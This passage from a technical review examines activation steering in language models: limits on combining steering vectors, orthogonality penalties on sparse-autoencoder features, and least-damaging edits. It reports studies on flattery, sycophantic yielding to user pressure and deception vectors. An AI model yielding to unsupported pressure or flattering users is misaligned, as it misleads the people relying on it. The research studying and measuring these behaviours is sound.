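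Deng's component tests separate the two causes better. The full method changes only the output of the attention blocks, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. It keeps that output's length constant and makes the vectors perpendicular. Deng removed or changed one constraint at a time and measured accuracy in mathematics and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

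| Condition | Maths problems solved, out of 50 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46 | 14.82 |
| All constraints | 49 | 15.15 |
| Vectors overlap, length held constant | 46 | 15.49 |
| All constraints, but applied to the whole layer's output | 2 | Not reported |
| Plain addition | 2 | 25,173 |

When length was held constant in the attention output, overlapping vectors did little general damage, and the model could still write coherently. However, the behaviours were harder to control separately, because the one with the dominant direction overwhelmed the others in the text.

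Keeping the activation's length normal is not enough to prevent collapse. In the version that changed the whole layer's output, the model solved only two problems, even though the length stayed constant and the steering vectors were perpendicular. Small rotations of the whole residual stream at twelve layers may add up to a large one, which leaves the activation pointing in an abnormal direction.

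The stable versions also used weak steering, with strengths of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, so the added part was at most about 15% as long as the attention output. The tests cover only three directions, and a difference of three problems out of 50 could easily be due to chance.

### Observed counts and calculated budgets

The earlier budgets assumed 4,096 dimensions, a million random feature directions and ten features already active. With these values, s behaviours fit within the typical-case linear budget if α is at most √(16.8/s). The next table compares this limit with the experimental results.

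| Study | Behaviours together | Result | Largest α in the linear budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 2 | Worked, with large differences between languages | 2.9 |
| Subbiah and colleagues | 2 | Expression fell, and coherence depended on the method | 2.9 |
| Radevski and colleagues | 2 to 3 | Almost always failed | 2.9 to 2.4 |
| Deng, plain addition | 3, at twelve layers | Collapsed | 2.4 |
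| Subbiah and colleagues | 4 | Little or no expression with most methods | 2.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 10, trained together | Most gains disappeared | 1.3 |

The observed counts are much closer to the linear budget than to the 193 behaviours that basis pursuit would allow. But this is weak evidence for the linear budget, because none of these studies reports the number of features already active, the error that later layers tolerate, or the steering strength in units of a normal feature value. Without these measurements, we can't tell whether a failure at two behaviours is inside or outside the budget.

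In the sums that Radevski and colleagues tested, a multiplier of three would correspond to an α of about 3 if each difference-of-means vector contained only its intended feature. With ten features active, steering two behaviours would then use about 28 units of the budget and steering three would use about 37, both above the limit of 26.8.

Going slightly over the limit should not make a model incoherent, though. At 37 units, the normal approximation still predicts less than one false detection among the million features. On these assumptions, the model broke down much earlier than random overlaps alone would explain.

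Contaminated vectors could explain part of the gap. If each had a cosine of only about 0.55 with its intended direction, as in the earlier estimate for 120 active background features, three vectors would use about 99 units and cause about 660 false detections. Nobody has measured the contamination of these vectors, or how many false detections a model can tolerate.

Estimates of how many behaviours can be steered at once are probably too high if they assume random feature directions, because related features cluster. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) argues that adding features works only up to a certain density, beyond which false activations make the output incoherent. In its experiments, clusters of related features made the safe region smaller and the collapse sharper than the theory for random directions predicted.

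The other failures are weaker evidence about the budget. Many of the style vectors were probably close to the limit of coherence when used alone. If one vector already uses the whole budget, s perpendicular vectors fit only if each is weakened by a factor of √s, whatever the budget's size. The loss of coherence with two vectors at full strength is consistent with a limit on total length, but it doesn't show where that limit is. The averages of unit vectors failed because they pushed too weakly to express the traits. The trained interventions have no fixed α to compare with the budget.

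A more direct test would compare s perpendicular vectors, each at strength α, with one vector at strength α√s. In both cases the total added vector has the same length and is added at the same layer, so random overlaps should disturb the untargeted readings equally. If the combination did more damage, something besides total length would also have to limit steering. If the damage were equal, the number of behaviours would matter mainly because each one adds length.

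## Whether making directions more orthogonal reduces side effects

Changing the overlap between directions is a stronger test of whether it causes side effects than correlating side effects with angles, because a correlation can't show cause. Researchers have retrained a model so that its feature directions overlap less, searched for edits that avoid crowded directions, and removed the overlap between steering vectors. Retraining gave the clearest positive result, although it mainly improved control of the target. The other approaches helped less than the additive model predicts.

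### A bound on the error after an intervention

*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) compares a steered model with an ideal one in which only the target feature changes. The ideal model's logits are Uz for a fixed matrix U. The steered model reads each feature with that feature's own direction, so it works from AᵀAz instead of z. Any difference between the two models comes from AᵀA − I, whose entries are the overlaps between different feature directions.

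Steering adds α to one feature's value. Converting logits into probabilities at least halves the length of any difference between them. Averaged over the choice of steered feature, the expected squared error in the output probabilities is therefore at most

½‖U‖² (E‖(AᵀA − I)z‖² + α²(m − 1)ω),

where ‖U‖ is the most that U can stretch a vector and ω is the mean squared overlap between two different feature directions. The first term inside the brackets is the interference already present, and the second is what steering adds. If k features are active at random, with independent values of mean zero and variance 1, the bound becomes

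½‖U‖² (m − 1)ω(k + α²).

The factor k + α² also appeared in the earlier estimate for random directions. The new result is that the bound on the output error shrinks in proportion to ω.

However, ω can't fall far. For the 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions that Miller and colleagues used, (m − 1)ω is at least about 27 by the Welch argument, and random directions already come close to that minimum. Training can therefore undo clustering, but it can't make the total overlap among so many features small. The error bound is also loose. In a simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions, lower overlap reduced the error, but the error was well below the bound.

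### Retraining a model around less crowded features

Miller and colleagues started with a pretrained SAE for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further with a penalty on the squared overlaps between its decoder directions. The SAE has about two billion pairs of directions, so each training step penalised only the pairs among 1,024 randomly chosen directions. They then inserted the SAE halfway through the model, so that all information had to pass through 20 active features per token. They froze the decoder and fine-tuned the model around it on maths problems.

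They did this with no penalty and with three penalty strengths. Overlap fell as the penalty rose, while accuracy on school maths problems did not change significantly.

To test steering, they found 12 features that each represented a man's first name and chose 30 word problems about a man. Whenever the original name's feature became active, they switched it off and activated the feature for another name. Trying every ordered pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 tests. An isolated intervention would change the name without affecting the reasoning.

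The share of answers containing the correct new name rose with each increase in the penalty, from 62.2% with no penalty to 74.9% with the strictest. Reasoning accuracy stayed between 60% and 66% at every setting.

Two other metrics come closer to measuring side effects. One is the share of the original answer's wording that remains in the same order, and the other is how much the pattern of active features changes, where zero means no change.

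| Penalty | Original wording kept | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty improved both measures slightly, but the weaker ones made both worse, even though they also reduced overlap. If overlap alone determined the side effects, every reduction should have helped. Miller and colleagues trained only one model at each penalty, so differences between training runs could explain the irregular pattern.

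Swapping other concepts also gave uneven results. For animals, the share of wording kept rose from 0.761 to 0.819 under the strictest penalty. For locations, the penalty hardly affected this share, but swaps changed the pattern of active features less. In Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties made the new name appear more often and the old one disappear more reliably.

So the clearest gain was in the intended effect. Intact reasoning is weak evidence of isolation, because a person's name doesn't affect the answer to a maths problem, and the model without a penalty reasoned just as well after a swap.

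The SAE with the strictest penalty also used only about two-thirds as many features as the unpenalised one. If the unpenalised SAE used all its features, losing a third of them would reduce the minimum total disturbance caused by one push at α = 1 from about 27 to 18, even if the rest were arranged no better. Some of the benefit may therefore come from storing fewer features.

### Finding the least disruptive edit

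*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* leaves the features where they are and looks for a better way to move the activation. If an edit changes the activation by Δ, the collateral damage is the mean squared shift in the readings of non-target features:

ΔᵀΣΔ,

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ over the non-target feature directions f. The edit must preserve the activation's length, which the method scales to 1, and give it a chosen cosine with the target direction. On an ordinary sphere with the target direction at the north pole, the activations that meet both conditions form a circle of latitude. The task is to find the point on that circle with the least damage.

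If the feature directions spread evenly over the space, Σ is a multiple of the identity, and the damage is proportional to the squared distance moved. The best edit is then spherical interpolation, which rotates the activation directly towards the target direction until the cosine between them reaches the chosen value. This edit also minimises the worst-case damage when the other feature directions are unknown.

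When features cluster, a larger change to the activation can do less damage. Suppose the activation is (1, 0, 0), the target direction is (0, 0, 1) and the required cosine is 0.6. Interpolation gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). If many other features point along (0, 0.6, 0.8), this raises each of their readings by 0.48. Moving to (0.64, −0.48, 0.6) reaches the same cosine with the target but raises those readings by only 0.19. However, this second edit moves the activation by 0.85 instead of 0.63, which disturbs features in other directions more.

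Nobody can list all the features, so the researchers replace Σ with the second moment of the activations, which is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. Under the additive model, this gives more weight to features that are often or strongly active and accounts for features that occur together. It gives little weight to rare features, so it may do little to protect one that matters for safety but seldom appears in web text.

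The tests covered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used six small benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At the same rate of steering success, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher with the method than with plain vector addition. But spherical interpolation, which ignores clustering, did almost as well. The next table averages the results over all steering strengths.

| Model | Success, interpolation | Success, weighted method | Accuracy, interpolation | Accuracy, weighted method |
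|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Most of the advantage over plain addition must therefore come from what the two methods share. Both preserve the activation's length and adjust the required cosine to each token, whereas plain addition uses the same vector for every token.

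The weighting may have helped so little because the researchers took only one small optimisation step away from the interpolated solution. Before the adjustments that preserve length and the target cosine, that step undoes 60% of the movement along the direction where Σ is largest, but only 0.6% along a direction where Σ is a hundredth as large. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what a full correction for clustering could achieve.

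In Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlation between the damage measure and accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. However, the comparison pooled weak and strong steering. Stronger steering moves the activation further and lowers accuracy, so the distance moved might have predicted accuracy just as well. The correlation supports the claim that larger disturbances do more harm, but it does not show that weighting them by Σ predicts accuracy better than distance alone.

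### When the exact correction does worse

A full correction can also backfire. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) measured how steering vectors changed the activity of SAE features and fitted a matrix B that predicts the changes from a steering vector v as Bv. This method doesn't rely on the angles between directions, because B is fitted to the measured effects.

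With B in hand, the obvious choice is the vector whose predicted effects come closest to raising the target feature by one and leaving every other feature unchanged. The pseudoinverse of B gives this least-squares solution:

v = (BᵀB)⁻¹bⱼ,

where bⱼ is the row of B for the target feature. A simpler rule pushes mainly along bⱼ itself, the direction predicted to raise the target most for a given length. When the researchers steered towards London, the pseudoinverse solution scored 0.07 and the simpler rule 0.54.

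One likely reason is that the inverse magnifies measurement errors. Suppose bⱼ has equal components along two perpendicular directions, and the total squared response of all features is 100 times larger along the first. The simpler rule weights the two directions equally, while the pseudoinverse gives the second 100 times the weight of the first. If both rules' vectors have the same length, the pseudoinverse's vector should, according to B, have 71% of the other's effect on the target and produce a fiftieth of the total squared response. But the features barely respond along the second direction, so bⱼ's component there may be mostly noise. If so, the pseudoinverse's vector will hardly affect the target.

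The pseudoinverse also counts a change in any other feature as an error. Text about London should also activate features for the Thames, England and large cities, so a vector that suppresses them may not produce recognisable text about London. A third possibility is that the linear prediction fails for such an unusual vector. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right.

Without the condition on length, minimising ΔᵀΣΔ for a given push along the target direction a gives a vector proportional to Σ⁻¹a, which has the same form as the pseudoinverse solution. Taking only one small step may have kept the weighted method from failing in the same way, while also removing most of its possible benefit. Protecting a short list of named features, as described earlier, is also safer because it imposes far fewer conditions on the vector.

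### Orthogonalised and rotated steering vectors

It is simpler to remove the overlap between the steering vectors themselves. For two unit vectors v₁ and v₂ with cosine c, the orthogonalised versions are

v₁ − cv₂ and v₂ − cv₁.

Each new vector is perpendicular to the other behaviour's original vector, but the two new vectors are not perpendicular to each other. This is the earlier method of protecting a named feature, with each behaviour's original vector as its probe. It weakens the intended effect because each new vector, once rescaled to length 1, moves its own target's reading only √(1 − c²) times as far as the original did, where c is the cosine similarity between the original vectors. This factor is 0.8 when c = 0.6 and 0.54 when c = 0.84.

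Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried making directions more orthogonal for two behaviours that are easy to confuse. These are yielding to unsupported pressure, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects, and rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset lowered yielding by 33 percentage points but also lowered rational updating by about 50.

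Each behaviour's direction was computed from the average change in the activation when the user sent a second message containing either pressure or evidence. Across four models and four datasets, the average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84. Some of this alignment may come from the method. Both directions were measured against a conversation with no second message, so both include the effect of adding any second message. Using a neutral second message as the baseline would remove that effect.

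Ma and colleagues then steered with the original and orthogonalised vectors on a set of questions about common misconceptions. They called a setting selective if steering improved rational updating without increasing yielding, both when the evidence came as a reference note and when the user presented it as a personal claim. Orthogonalising raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. It rose in three models and fell from 2 to 1 in Llama 3.1 8B.

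This supports the theory only slightly. The test set had 120 questions, and in at least five of the ten selective settings, each measure of updating improved by only one question. Ma and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

*ORBIT* leaves the vectors overlapping and combines them in one rotation. For each attribute, it takes the difference-of-means vector and the main remaining direction of variation between contrasting examples. It then rotates the part of the activation that lies in the span of all these directions towards a weighted sum of the attribute vectors, and leaves the rest unchanged. At each token, the sum includes only the attributes that the activation points away from.

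*ORBIT* compares its method with simpler ways of combining rotations. One of these rotates towards each attribute in turn and keeps only the part of each later change that is perpendicular to the previous attribute's plane. When used to steer Llama 3.2 3B towards empathy and flattery, it raised empathy from 6.75 to between 7.25 and 7.56 out of 10 but left flattery at about 2. *ORBIT*'s method raised empathy to 8.75 and flattery from 1.94 to 3.44, with slightly lower coherence. Keeping the changes perpendicular was therefore not enough to steer both behaviours.

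The shared rotation doesn't account for most of *ORBIT*'s success either. After rotating, the method can also add a vector inside the shared subspace. Across pairs of traits in Qwen 2.5 7B, the average trait score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the vector added at its standard strength. Accuracy on general benchmarks mostly stayed within three percentage points of the unsteered model's, but these benchmarks do not measure side effects on other behaviours.

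*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It trains vectors for the Big Five personality traits one after another, accounting for the shifts that earlier vectors cause. These vectors overlap less than separately trained ones, and the paper reports that they control the traits independently. But training each vector to work alongside the earlier ones could improve control even without reducing overlap, so the result doesn't show how much lower overlap helps. Low overlap also doesn't guarantee independence, since Yap found that nearly perpendicular vectors can change the same behaviour.

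### Overlap that carries meaning

All these methods risk removing overlap that reflects a real relationship between concepts. In *ORBIT*'s benchmark of 13 traits, the vectors for deception and dishonesty have a cosine similarity of 0.76. Making the deception vector orthogonal to the dishonesty vector would remove 58% of its squared length. The remainder might represent secrecy or manipulation, but it would no longer represent deception as a whole. Similarly, yielding to pressure and updating on evidence both involve changing an answer, so some of the overlap between their vectors may represent that change.

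One reply is that a model doesn't need overlapping directions to represent a relationship between concepts. It could represent deception by activating a dishonesty feature and an intent-to-mislead feature together, even if their directions are perpendicular. A model trained with less crowded features might reorganise its concepts this way.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the penalty changed the geometry of the features but not the concepts they encode, and they provide some evidence for this. A language model described features from passages that activated them, then chose which of five passages best matched each description. It chose correctly 37–47% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, with no significant difference between penalties. The features they examined also kept the same positions in the SAE at every penalty.

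The test only partly supports that conclusion. It checks which passages activate a feature, but not whether steering with the feature still produces the whole concept. It also covers only features that stayed active, so it would miss any concepts that disappeared when the strictest penalty left a third of the features inactive.

The reply is even weaker when someone orthogonalises steering vectors after training, because the model's later layers have not adapted to the change and nothing replaces what was removed. The earlier prompting test for real dependence could help show which overlaps to keep. If prompts that make a model deceptive always make it dishonest too, removing the overlap between those two directions would weaken the steering without preventing a side effect.
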